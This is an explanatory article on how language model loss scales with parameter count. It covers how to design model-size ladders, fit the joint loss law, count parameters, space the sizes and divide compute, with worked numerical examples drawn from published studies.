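# Measuring how language model performance scales with parameter count: designing, fitting and judging a ladder of model sizes

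## What a ladder of model sizes is and what it measures

A model ladder is a series of language models of increasing size, all trained with the same recipe. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers measure how well each model in the ladder predicts, then fit a curve that relates performance to size. Developers use ladders mainly to forecast how a large model, called the target model, will perform before they commit to training it. They train several much smaller models and extend the curve to the target model's size.

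They work this way because a large run costs too much to repeat. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual cost of training a large model in the tens of millions of dollars. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that a developer can typically afford to train such a model only once, so the settings have to be right before the run begins. By contrast, the same paper estimates that training a 400-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens takes about one thirty-thousandth of the computation used to train Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Many small runs still add up, and experiments now account for more of the cost of developing a model than the final training run does, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

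### The basic quantities

The size of a model is its parameter count, N, the number of weights that training adjusts. Researchers disagree about whether to include the embeddings, the table of weights that turns each word piece into a list of numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, left them out because the trend with size was cleaner without them, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. The choice hardly matters for very large models, but embeddings can be a large share of a small model's parameters, so its parameter count is hard to interpret without knowing whether they are included.

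The amount of training data, D, is the number of tokens the model processes during training, so a passage it processes twice counts twice. Tokens are the word pieces that a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into, and the same text yields a different D under a different tokenizer.

Performance means, first of all, loss. At each position in a held-out text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. A model with an average loss of 2.0 gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.135, or roughly one in seven.

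Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the whole training run. For a dense transformer, the standard architecture in which every token passes through every weight, it is close to

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many, which adds four more. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their theory, has 70 billion parameters, embeddings included, and processed 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The formula leaves out some operations, including part of the work of comparing each token with earlier ones,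 but it is good enough for most purposes. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in full for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, the results ranged from 1 percent below the formula to 10 percent above it.

The other settings that the researcher chooses are called hyperparameters. They include the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and its schedule over the run, the batch size, the weight decay, the optimizer, and the ratio of width to depth. The formulas below depend on N and D alone, so they make sense only if the researcher has set the hyperparameters comparably well at every size.

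### Power laws, and the floor that bends them

The central empirical finding about ladders is that loss falls roughly as a power of size. In its simplest form,

L(N) = a × N^(−α),

where a is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − α log N. This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α, which is why researchers plot loss against size with both axes logarithmic. On such a plot equal distances stand for equal ratios, and a power law turns every doubling of N into the same percentage cut in the loss.

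Kaplan and colleagues fitted this form and found α ≈ 0.076, with N excluding embedding parameters. Doubling the size then multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95, a cut of about 5 percent. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calculates that, with an exponent this small, halving the loss would take about ten thousand times as many parameters. The law is useful for forecasting because it holds regularly over many orders of magnitude, so the losses of small models can be used to predict the loss of a much larger one.

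A pure power law can't hold forever, because it falls toward zero. Text is not fully predictable. After "She opened the door and saw" many continuations are reasonable, and even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over them. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero, though they saw no sign of it in their data. The usual remedy is to add a constant:

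L(N) = E + A × N^(−α).

Here E is the irreducible loss, the level that the loss approaches as resources grow without limit. Only the part of the loss above E follows a power law. On logarithmic axes the curve starts out steep and levels off, with a slope of −α × (L − E)/L, where (L − E)/L is the share of the loss that is still reducible. Plotting log(L − E) instead of log L gives a straight line, but this requires a value for E, which can't be observed directly and is estimated in the same fit as the other parameters.

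### The joint loss law

Size is one of two resources. The formula most researchers now use treats size and data together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave each term a meaning. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, and should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The term A/N^α is the penalty for finite size: even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal. The term B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since a real model takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. From their 2022 experiments they estimated

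E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28,

with N including embeddings. Later sections use these values for illustration only, and two cautions go with them. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the underlying data and disputed both the estimates and their reported precision. And even a flawless fit would describe one tokenizer, one body of text and one way of training. Kaplan and colleagues made the same point about their own constants, which depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer and so have no fundamental meaning. Someone with a different recipe has to fit new ones.

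The additive form is also an assumption. It means that the penalty for small size is the same however much data the model sees, and that the penalty for limited data is the same whatever the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues motivated it with a standard decomposition from statistics, and it has fitted well enough to become the default, but in some other forms the two effects interact.

To see how E affects a forecast, suppose that data are unlimited, so the last term vanishes, and that the 2022 constants are exactly right. The last column gives the forecast from a straight line drawn through only the first two losses on logarithmic axes.

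| Parameters (N) | Size penalty A/N^α | Loss by the formula | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.774 | 2.464 | 2.464 |
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 2.044 | 2.044 |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 1.852 | 1.695 |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 1.764 | 1.406 |

At 100 billion parameters, the straight line gives a loss well below 1.69, a level that no model can reach on these assumptions. The error is nearly invisible at the bottom of the ladder. Between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, the average slope of the bent curve is 0.081, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for their straight line, though the match is partly luck because the two studies used different data and counted parameters differently. A third model of about 316 million parameters, midway between those sizes on a log scale, would have a loss only 0.03 below the line, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated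 that changing the random seed alone moves the loss by roughly 0.02.

The table also shows that the exponents 0.076 and 0.34 can't be compared to judge whether size matters more in one study than in the other, because the first describes the whole loss and the second describes only the part above the floor.

### One recipe, many sizes

A set of models is a ladder if a single rule generates all of them. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) called such a rule a scaling policy and required that it fully determine how to get from a small model to a large one, with no further search or design. In their language experiments, they started from a base model and repeatedly divided its parameter count by four, up to six times, mostly by making the layers narrower, and held all hyperparameters fixed. Such a series is continuous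 in the sense that the rule could also produce a size in between, and the researcher would expect its loss to lie on the same curve.

A recent example is *nanochat*, a small open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training language models. The user sets only the model's depth (its number of layers), and the program derives the width, number of attention heads, learning rate, length of training and weight decay from it. Karpathy's notes, reposted as *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (2026), describe the aim as optimizing a whole family of models "controlled by a single dial" instead of one particular model. He argues that this justifies confidence in the extrapolation when it is time to pay for the big run.

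As the example shows, settings in a common recipe can change with model size, as long as they follow a rule that the researcher sets in advance and can give a reason for. In *nanochat*, the learning rate and the number of training tokens both change this way. Sometimes keeping one thing constant requires changing another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ladder for a production model whose final run would repeat some datasets many times. A small model trained on the same datasets would need far fewer tokens and so would repeat them less, and its results would not reflect the effects of the final run's repetition. The developers therefore gave the smaller models reduced versions of each source, which kept the number of passes through it about equal to that of the final run.

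The Beam developers also used their ladder to compare recipes. They fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is the floor, to a baseline and tested every proposed change to the data, training method or number format at each size on the ladder. A change that helps the smallest model may help less as models grow, which a test at a single size can't reveal.

Comparing two models from different projects gives much weaker evidence about the effect of size, even when the projects are similar. Gopher and Chinchilla came from the same company, used about the same training compute and drew on the same collection of text. Gopher has four times as many parameters, yet Chinchilla had lower loss on all 19 subsets of the Pile (a public collection of texts) on which Hoffmann and colleagues compared them. A plot of loss against parameter count for these two models would wrongly suggest that larger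 models are worse.

The joint loss law explains the reversal. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens and Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion. With the 2022 constants, Gopher has a smaller size penalty (0.05 against 0.08) but a much larger data penalty (0.25 against 0.16), so its predicted loss is higher, at 1.99 against Chinchilla's 1.94. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different weighting of the text sources, and each of these may account for part of the gap. Models from two different companies differ in more ways, and many of those differences are usually secret.

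A ladder measures only how loss changes with model size when everything else follows a particular recipe. If the recipe gives larger models more data, the slope of the curve reflects the combined effect of parameters and data.

### How the method developed

Researchers studied how error falls with more data long before they had large language models, but the modern line of work begins with *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu. They trained models for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on successively larger portions of each dataset, searching for the best model size at each step. Error fell as a power of dataset size in all four fields. The exponents were smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that most theoretical work predicted, and for language models they were between 0.06 and 0.09. Better architectures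 lowered the curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues also described the general shape of the curve, which later researchers take for granted. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. Its error then follows a power law over a long range and finally reaches a floor, which they had observed only in toy problems.

Their main variable was data. Rosenfeld and colleagues gave model size equal attention and proposed an error formula with one power-law term for data, one for size and a constant, the same form as the joint loss law above. They applied a further function to this formula to cover the stage at which a model merely guesses. To test extrapolation on one image dataset and one language dataset, they fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and predicted the error at full scale to within about 5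 percent. The result is encouraging, though their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, excluding word embeddings.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, applied the approach to transformers over a far wider range of sizes, from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. They reported separate power laws for size, data and compute, none of which included a floor. Their paper persuaded much of the field that larger models would keep improving predictably, so developers built larger models but kept training them on around 300 billion tokens.

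Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. Because they varied size and data independently, they could estimate both penalties. They concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had favored size. Later researchers traced the disagreement largely to how the two groups had trained their small models and counted their parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test their rule, and the joint loss law has been the standard form since.

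### The four stages of the work

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, divide the estimation of a scaling law into four stages: design, training, evaluation and fitting. In the design stage, researchers choose the architecture, hyperparameters and data mixture for every model size and decide how many tokens to train each model on. They then train the models and evaluate each one on the quantity they care about, usually the loss on held-out text. The result is a list of pairs of scale and loss, from which a fitting algorithm estimates the law's parameters, such as E, A and α.

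The list often has no more than a few dozen entries, and it doesn't record how well each run went. If the smallest model was trained with a badly chosen learning rate, its loss is too high, which makes the fitted curve too steep at that end and shifts the forecast for the target model.

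## Choosing the model sizes

A model's parameter count follows from several whole-number choices about its network, so researchers can't set it directly, and very different networks can have the same count. Choosing the sizes for a ladder therefore means choosing a list of networks. Researchers also have to decide how to count the parameters, how far apart to space the sizes and how much of the budget to allocate to each.

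### Building a model of a given size

A transformer passes each token through a stack of similar layers. The number of layers is the model's depth, l. Between layers, a list of numbers represents each token, and the length of that list is the model's width, d.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. It uses four matrices of d × d weights, 4d² in all, and divides the width among several heads that compare tokens independently. In the standard design more heads means smaller heads, so their number doesn't affect the parameter count. The feed-forward part expands each token's list to a greater length and then shrinks it back. The feed-forward ratio is that greater length divided by d. At the traditional ratio of 4, the two feed-forward matrices hold 8d² weights, so a layer has 12d² and the whole stack has about

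N ≈ 12 × d² × l,

not counting embeddings. Many recent models use a feed-forward part with three matrices. Their designers often lower the ratio to 8/3, which brings the total back to 8d². If they keep the ratio at 4, a layer has 16d² weights.

By this formula, a model with a width of 512 and 64 layers, one with a width of 1,024 and 16 layers, and one with a width of 2,048 and 4 layers all have 201 million parameters. Their aspect ratios (width divided by depth) are 8, 64 and 512. A curve L(N) gives all three the same loss. If their actual losses differ, the results from a ladder whose shape varies irregularly between sizes will scatter around the curve, and a ladder that goes from deep small models to wide large ones will have a slope that partly reflects shape.

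The usual remedy is to hold the aspect ratio roughly constant. Width and depth then grow together and N grows as the cube of the width, so doubling N means increasing each by only about 26 percent. The available sizes are widely spaced because the number of layers must be whole, the head size must divide the width, and GPUs work best when matrix dimensions are multiples of 8. Lourie and colleagues built the following ladder under these constraints, with a head size of 64. The layer weights column gives 12d²l for each shape, and the last column gives their own count, explained below.

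| Width | Layers | Heads | Aspect ratio | Weights in the layers | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 1 | 32 | 0.1 million | 3.47 million |
| 128 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 0.8 million | 7.78 million |
| 256 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 3.1 million | 17.1 million |
| 384 | 6 | 6 | 64 | 10.6 million | 32.4 million |
| 512 | 10 | 8 | 51 | 31.5 million | 62.6 million |
| 768 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 84.9 million | 133 million |
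| 1,024 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 201 million | 270 million |

The target sizes were powers of two, from about 4.2 million to 268 million parameters. The smallest model was 17 percent below its target. This does no harm as long as the fit uses the actual parameter count, because the sizes don't have to be round numbers.

### How shape affects the loss

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the ratio of width to depth hardly affects the final loss, so for several years researchers had little reason to worry about shape. Most ladders and commercial models ended up near a single line of width against depth. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied the shape. They trained 22 models between 50 million and 2 billion parameters, with 11 widths from 256 to 3,072 and 18 depths from 3 to 80. The models fall into five size groups, each with a tolerance of 5 percent. At the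 larger sizes, each group has one model of ordinary shape, one wide and one deep. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens, using a learning-rate rule designed to carry over between sizes and shapes.

For a given number of arithmetic operations, the deeper models reached lower loss. Among three models of about 1 billion parameters, with 8, 18 and 36 layers, average benchmark accuracy also rose with depth. For a given number of GPU-hours, however, the wider models did better. McLeish and colleagues attribute this mostly to their software, which split each matrix across several chips but didn't assign different layers to different chips. A laboratory with another setup could get a different ranking by GPU-hours, though the ranking by operations should stay the same.

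Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 30 architectures between 17 million and 7 billion parameters. In their fit, the best width grows as C^0.34 and the best depth only as C^0.12, and adding layers beyond a critical depth raises the loss. Their main example is a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters whose loss was 0.12 nats higher than that of a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The joint loss law, with its 2022 constants, attributes less than 0.005 nats of that gap to the difference in size. The exponents deserve more caution because N grows as width squared times depth, so they imply that the best parameter count grows as C^0.80, far faster than the C^0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

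Part of the conflict may come from training. Very deep networks are harder to train, and using settings that suit a shallower network can raise their loss and make the shape look worse than it is. *Depth Memory* (2026) offers some evidence that the best shape depends on the design. It compares several aspect ratios at fixed sizes of 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters. A transformer variant called LDM did best with moderate aspect ratios at 400 million parameters, but improved steadily with depth at 1.6 billion. A competing variant, which becomes less stable as models grow, no longer benefited from added depth at the larger size.

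Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) points out that growing width and depth in proportion is common practice, but that existing theory could not show it to be compute-optimal. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) has since derived such a rule from an assumption about the loss, namely that it contains a penalty a/d for limited width and a penalty b/l for limited depth. Minimizing a/d + b/l while holding d²l fixed gives

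d/l = a/(2b),

which is the same aspect ratio at every size. Both penalties then fall as N^(−1/3), close to the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated. The result depends on both penalties falling at the same rate. If the width penalty fell more slowly than the depth penalty, the best models would become relatively wider as they grew, as Fahim and Karim propose.

The models in a ladder need to follow the same shape rule as the target model, but the rule doesn't have to give the best possible shape. A forecast from models with an aspect ratio of 64 is weak evidence about a target with a ratio of 200. One check that takes little compute is to train a wider and a deeper version of a middle size. If their losses differ from the standard model's by no more than changing the random seed would cause, small departures from the rule are harmless.

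The choice of models can change the result even when their shapes are similar. McLeish and colleagues picked five Gemstones that closely matched five of Hoffmann and colleagues' models in size, aspect ratio and training tokens. When they refitted each dataset using only its five models, the exponent that relates the best parameter count to compute rose from 0.51 to 0.61 for the Hoffmann data and fell from 0.70 to 0.63 for the Gemstones. An increase of 0.10 in this exponent doubles the recommended model size over a thousandfold increase in compute. Both subsets satisfied a published rule of thumb that five models are enough.

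### Counting the parameters

Besides its layers, a language model has two matrices whose size depends on the vocabulary. The embedding matrix has one row of d numbers for each of the V vocabulary entries. The unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's output into a score for every entry, has another V × d weights. Some models use one matrix for both.

The model card of Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026), part of an openly published ladder called Delphi, gives enough detail to count all the parameters. The model has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, a width d of 3,328, and 33 layers, each with 26 attention heads of dimension 128. The feed-forward block has three matrices and a hidden width of 4d, so each layer has 16d² weights, including attention.

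- Layers: 16 × 3,328² × 33 = 5,847,908,352
- Embedding and unembedding: 2 × 128,256 × 3,328 = 853,671,936
- Small scaling vectors: 231,424

The sum is 6,701,811,712, exactly the figure that Marin gives. The vocabulary matrices make up about 13 percent of it.

The same vocabulary takes up a much larger share of a small model. At a width of 768, the two vocabulary matrices hold 197 million weights. Twelve layers of that width hold about 85 million by the 12d² formula, or about 113 million with Delphi's larger feed-forward part, so the vocabulary matrices hold most of the model's weights in either case. The next table compares this small model, built in the Delphi style, with the 6.7-billion-parameter one. The last column gives the scaling exponent a researcher would calculate if the larger model's reducible loss were half the smaller one's.

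| What the count includes | Small model | Large model | Ratio | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers only | 113 million | 5.85 billion | 52 | 0.18 |
| Layers and unembedding | 212 million | 6.27 billion | 30 | 0.20 |
| Everything | 310 million | 6.70 billion | 22 | 0.23 |

The models and their losses are the same in every row, but the exponent rises by more than a quarter from row to row. The exponents of two ladders are comparable only if both use the same method of counting parameters.

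The best rule depends on what the count is for. Memory depends on all the weights. Compute doesn't, because looking up a row of the embedding matrix takes almost no arithmetic, while the unembedding matrix multiplies every token. Attention also does work that no weight accounts for, since comparing a token with earlier ones takes longer when the context is longer. Lourie and colleagues therefore use what they call effective parameters. For layers with 12d² weights,

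N_eff = 12d²l + Vd + ndl,

where n is the context length in tokens. This count leaves out the embedding matrix and adds a term for attention, so that C = 6 × N_eff × D holds exactly. In narrow models the attention term is large. With a context of 2,048 tokens, it adds 67 percent to the layers' count at a width of 256 and 6 percent at a width of 3,072. This is one reason why McLeish and colleagues found the plain rule of 6N operations per token too inaccurate for extreme shapes and wrote their own function for counting operations.

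Lourie and colleagues tested how much the parameter-counting rule affects a fitted curve by trying every combination of including or excluding attention, the embedding matrix and the unembedding matrix. The two matrices are the same size, so counting either one alone gives the same number, and the eight combinations reduce to six distinct counts. All six produced a reasonable scaling law, even though the fits used models of only about 4 to 34 million effective parameters. Inadequate tuning of the small models harmed the fits far more than the choice of counting rule did.

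This result is surprisingly mild for such small models. In the smallest model on their ladder, the unembedding matrix accounts for 93 percent of the effective parameters and the layers for only about 3 percent. From the bottom of the ladder to the top, the effective count grows 78-fold, while the number of weights in the layers grows about 2,000-fold. In their results, loss follows a regular curve under each count, but the six exponents are not interchangeable, and sizes that are evenly spaced under one count will be unevenly spaced under another. The researcher should choose the counting rule before the sizes, and publish the width, depth and vocabulary so that others can recount the parameters.

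Small inconsistencies in parameter counts have little effect on a scaling fit when the ladder is long. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) identifies three readings of Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter counts, which differ by up to 15.2 percent for the same model. The recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter holds under all three. A constant percentage error changes only the coefficient A, not the scaling exponent. Even if the full 15 percent error affected only one end of a ladder from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, a slope drawn between the ends would change by less than 3 percent.

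Mixture-of-experts models have both a total and an active parameter count. Each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the weights that one token uses. For example, suppose a model has 16 layers and a width d of 1,024, with eight experts of 8d² weights in each layer, and each token uses two of them. Its layers have 1.14 billion parameters in total and 336 million active ones. Training compute depends on the active count, and the memory needed to hold the model depends on the total. Neither count alone is enough to predict the loss, because adding experts can improve the model without changing the active count. A ladder of such models should keep the number of experts and the number used per token fixed, or include the number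 of experts in the formula as a second variable.

### Spacing the sizes

Once the counting rule is set, the researcher has to decide how far apart the sizes should be. Simple statistics gives a good first answer. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of N, and suppose that the logarithm of the loss falls on a straight line in x, apart from a random error of typical size σ at each model. If the researcher fits a line to n models, the variance of its prediction at a target size x* is

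σ² × (1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where x̄ is the average of the xᵢ. The square root of this expression is the standard error of the prediction. The last term usually dominates. Its numerator grows with the distance from the middle of the ladder to the target, and its denominator grows with the spread of the sizes.

Suppose the target is 1,000 times as large as the smallest model, or three decades above it, and that every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter, so training compute grows as N². The table gives the standard error for several ladders and the compute needed to train one model at each listed position, in units of the smallest run. The target run takes 1,000,000 units.

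| Sizes, relative to the smallest possible | Standard error at the target | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 3.8σ | 85 |
| Eight sizes spread evenly from 1 to 8 | 3.1σ | 142 |
| 12.5, 25, 50, 100 | 2.2σ | 13,281 |
| 1, 4.6, 21.5, 100 | 1.4σ | 10,487 |
| 1, 1, 100, 100 | 1.1σ | 20,002 |

Four model sizes, each double the last, give an error of 3.8σ, while four spread over a factor of 100 give 1.4σ. This comparison overstates the benefit of wide spacing, because the wide ladder also has a much larger top model and takes over a hundred times as much compute. Four doubling sizes that end at the same top model give 2.2σ and take 27 percent more compute than the wide ladder, so for a given largest model, spreading the sizes out is more accurate and takes less compute. Adding models within a narrow range helps much less. Going from four models to eight between sizes 1 and 8 lowers the error only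 from 3.8σ to 3.1σ.

These differences are large in practice. Kaplan and colleagues estimated random-seed noise of about 0.02, which is 0.8 percent of a loss of 2.5. If σ is 0.8 percent, then at a predicted loss of 2, an error of 3.8σ is about 0.06 nats and an error of 1.4σ is about 0.02 nats. The larger error exceeds the 0.05 nats that separate Gopher and Chinchilla under the joint loss law. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the irreducible loss is also unknown and small models are harder to tune well.

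Lourie and colleagues likewise argue that a few well-separated sizes should be far more informative than many close ones. When they compared two places to put the normalization layers in a transformer, they used only three sizes, about 4, 34 and 134 million effective parameters. They fitted the law to the two smaller sizes and used the largest to check it. Small models take so little compute that the researchers could try hundreds of settings. By their calculation, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

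### Reasons to train more sizes

The loss has a floor, so the line bends, and detecting the bend takes at least three model sizes. Putting every run at one end of the range or the other, as in the last row of the table, would be best only if the line were known to be straight. With the 2022 constants and unlimited data, a straight line drawn between models of 100 million and 10 billion parameters passes 0.09 above the true loss at 1 billion, which is several times the noise from random seeds. For a line drawn between 100 million and 1 billion, the gap midway is only about 0.03. Wide spacing therefore also makes the bend easier to detect, provided that there are sizes in between.

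Additional sizes also make bad runs easier to detect. A curve with a floor has three unknowns (E, A and α), so it can pass exactly through almost any three plausible points. If the middle run went badly, the fitted curve will have the wrong curvature but still match all three points, and the researcher will see no discrepancy. With a fourth size, a bad run can show up as a mismatch between the curve and the points, but the researcher often can't tell which run caused it. With five or six sizes, the researcher can refit the curve with each size left out in turn and see whether the forecast jumps.

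Runs at the ends of the ladder need the most care. A straight-line forecast is a weighted sum of the measured log losses, and Lourie and colleagues call the weight of each measurement its leverage:

h_j = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(x_j − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

For the ladder 1, 2, 4, 8 and a target of 1,000, the weights are −2.3, −0.6, 1.1 and 2.8. If poor tuning makes the smallest model's loss 1 percent too high, the forecast comes out about 2.3 percent too low. On the ladder that spans a factor of 100, the same error lowers the forecast by 0.65 percent. The largest model has the greatest weight on both ladders, so an error in its loss changes the forecast most.

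### Dividing the budget

Researchers who tune each size separately also have to decide how many runs each one gets. Lourie and colleagues derive an answer from the leverage formula. They assume that the researcher tries M random settings at each size and keeps the best result, which then exceeds the true optimum by an amount proportional to M^(−2/γ). Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning how many independent directions in the settings really affect the loss. In their experiments γ was about 2 for small models and fell to 1 for larger ones. The aim is to minimize the sum of these errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its leverage, within a fixed compute budget. Among sizes with the same γ, the best number of runs is proportional to

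(|h_j| / N_j)^(γ/(γ+2)),

where N_j stands for the cost of one run at size j.

Their example has four evenly spaced sizes and a target one step above the largest, which gives leverages of −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. Suppose each step quadruples the compute per run, as happens when size and data both double, and the compute budget equals 1,000 runs of the smallest model. If the spread of losses between good and bad settings is the same at every size, the solution is about 98 runs at the smallest size, 13 at the third and 11 at the largest, which takes 68 percent of the compute. The second size has no leverage, so it gets a single run to anchor the fit.

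The calculation behind that single run assumes a straight line, but a researcher who wants to detect curvature needs good measurements in the middle of the ladder. The calculation also ignores noise from random seeds, and the allocation remains untested because Lourie and colleagues left that to future work. In their experiments, they ran between 826 and 934 settings at each of the four sizes used for fitting. The more robust part of the result is the general pattern of many runs at the small sizes and a few at the large ones, with most of the compute going to the large ones.

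For larger studies, which vary the amount of data or other settings as well as model size, an algorithm can choose the runs one at a time. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such algorithm, SL². It starts with the runs that need the least compute, about two and a half for each unknown in the formula, and fits the formula from many starting points. Several fits often match the small models about equally well but give different predictions for large ones. For each remaining run, SL² estimates how much the result would reduce the uncertainty at the target scale, both within each fit and between fits. It divides this reduction by a power of the run's compute, carries out the run with the highest score, and refits the formula.

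Li and colleagues tested SL² on eight collections of experiments with 65 formulas in all, revealing a run's result only after the method spent budget on it. They scored the forecasts by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The collection closest to a ladder has 404 available runs that vary N and D, plus seven large ones held out for testing. With 10 percent of the full budget, SL² reached 0.93 on this collection, compared with 0.91 for a fit to all the data, 0.79 for random selection and 0.68 for always choosing the run that used the least budget. At the largest budget tested on each collection, SL² matched or beat every rival selection method, though for two collections that was 50 percent of the full budget. On a collection that varies learning rate and batch size, SL² reached only 0.22, and a fit to all the data scored lower.

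A tenth of the budget can give a better forecast than all of it because the formulas are only approximations, and a fit to every run has to accommodate many small models that behave differently from the large ones. SL² also did better than simply dropping the runs that used the least compute. Averaged over the eight collections, it gave an R² of 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the half of the runs that used the most compute. SL² is less useful for a simple ladder. The joint loss law has five unknowns, so SL² would need about a dozen runs before it began to choose, and many ladders have fewer than that.

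Another way to save compute is to stop unpromising runs early. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, adapted successive halving, which gives models of many sizes the same initial compute, then continues training only the most promising. Small models improve sooner, so selecting on current loss tends to discard large models that would eventually reach a lower loss. Schram and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to predict how each loss curve would continue, and selected on the predicted loss.

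They tested both versions on 90 training curves from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Starting from 20 models, they obtained a law close to the one from complete training with 98.7 percent less compute. Nearly all of that saving came from stopping runs early. The predictions helped find models with lower loss, but in several tests plain successive halving gave an equally good or better law. The method's law relates compute to the lowest loss that any of the models reaches, so it doesn't need a model that never has the lowest loss at any amount of compute. A ladder measures loss against size, which requires a properly trained model at every point. All 90 models also learned from the same 10 billion tokens, so the law describes the best use of compute when the supply of text is fixed, while in most ladders the larger models train on more data.

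## Deciding how much data each size is trained on

How much the loss falls with parameter count depends on how many tokens each model is trained on. To show how large this effect can be, the table gives the losses predicted by the joint loss law, with the 2022 constants, for the same three model sizes under three rules for setting the token count. In the last column, every run uses 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, so a model ten times as large gets a tenth of the tokens.

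| Parameters (N) | 100 billion tokens each | 20 tokens per parameter | Equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.806 | 3.486 | 2.746 |
| 1 billion | 2.386 | 2.580 | 2.580 |
| 10 billion | 2.193 | 2.133 | 2.873 |
| Change, smallest to largest | −0.61 | −1.35 | +0.13 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the size penalty A/N^α falls by 0.61 in every column, and the rest of the change in loss comes from the data. With 100 billion tokens each, all three models have a data penalty of 0.34, so the loss falls by 0.61. At 20 tokens per parameter, the token count rises from 2 billion to 200 billion and the data penalty falls from 1.02 to 0.28, so the loss falls by a further 0.74. Under equal compute, the token count falls from 200 billion to 2 billion, and the largest model has the highest loss. A straight line between the end points on logarithmic axes would give an exponent of 0.053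 with 100 billion tokens each and 0.107 at 20 tokens per parameter.

Measurements from two published model families show the same contrast. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, while *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter. Both families were trained on the Pile, and *Cerebras-GPT* reports the loss of both on the Pile's test set. From 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, the Pythia loss fell from 1.720 to 1.582, a drop of 0.14. From 2.7 to 13 billion, the Cerebras-GPT loss fell from 1.834 to 1.572, a drop of 0.26. The Cerebras-GPT models span a slightly larger range of sizes, but their loss still fell more per doubling of parameters, by 0.12 compared with 0.07 for Pythia. The families also differ in architecture and training settings, so the data rule may not explain the whole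 difference. It probably explains most of it, since the joint loss law predicts drops of 0.10 for Pythia and 0.25 for Cerebras-GPT, even with constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to other text.

### The same tokens for every size

If every model gets the same number of tokens, the data penalty is a constant and the joint loss law becomes

L(N) = (E + B/D^β) + A/N^α.

Training every model on the same text isolates the effect of size. This design suits a researcher who wants to know how much a larger model would gain from that text, or how size changes what a model learns.

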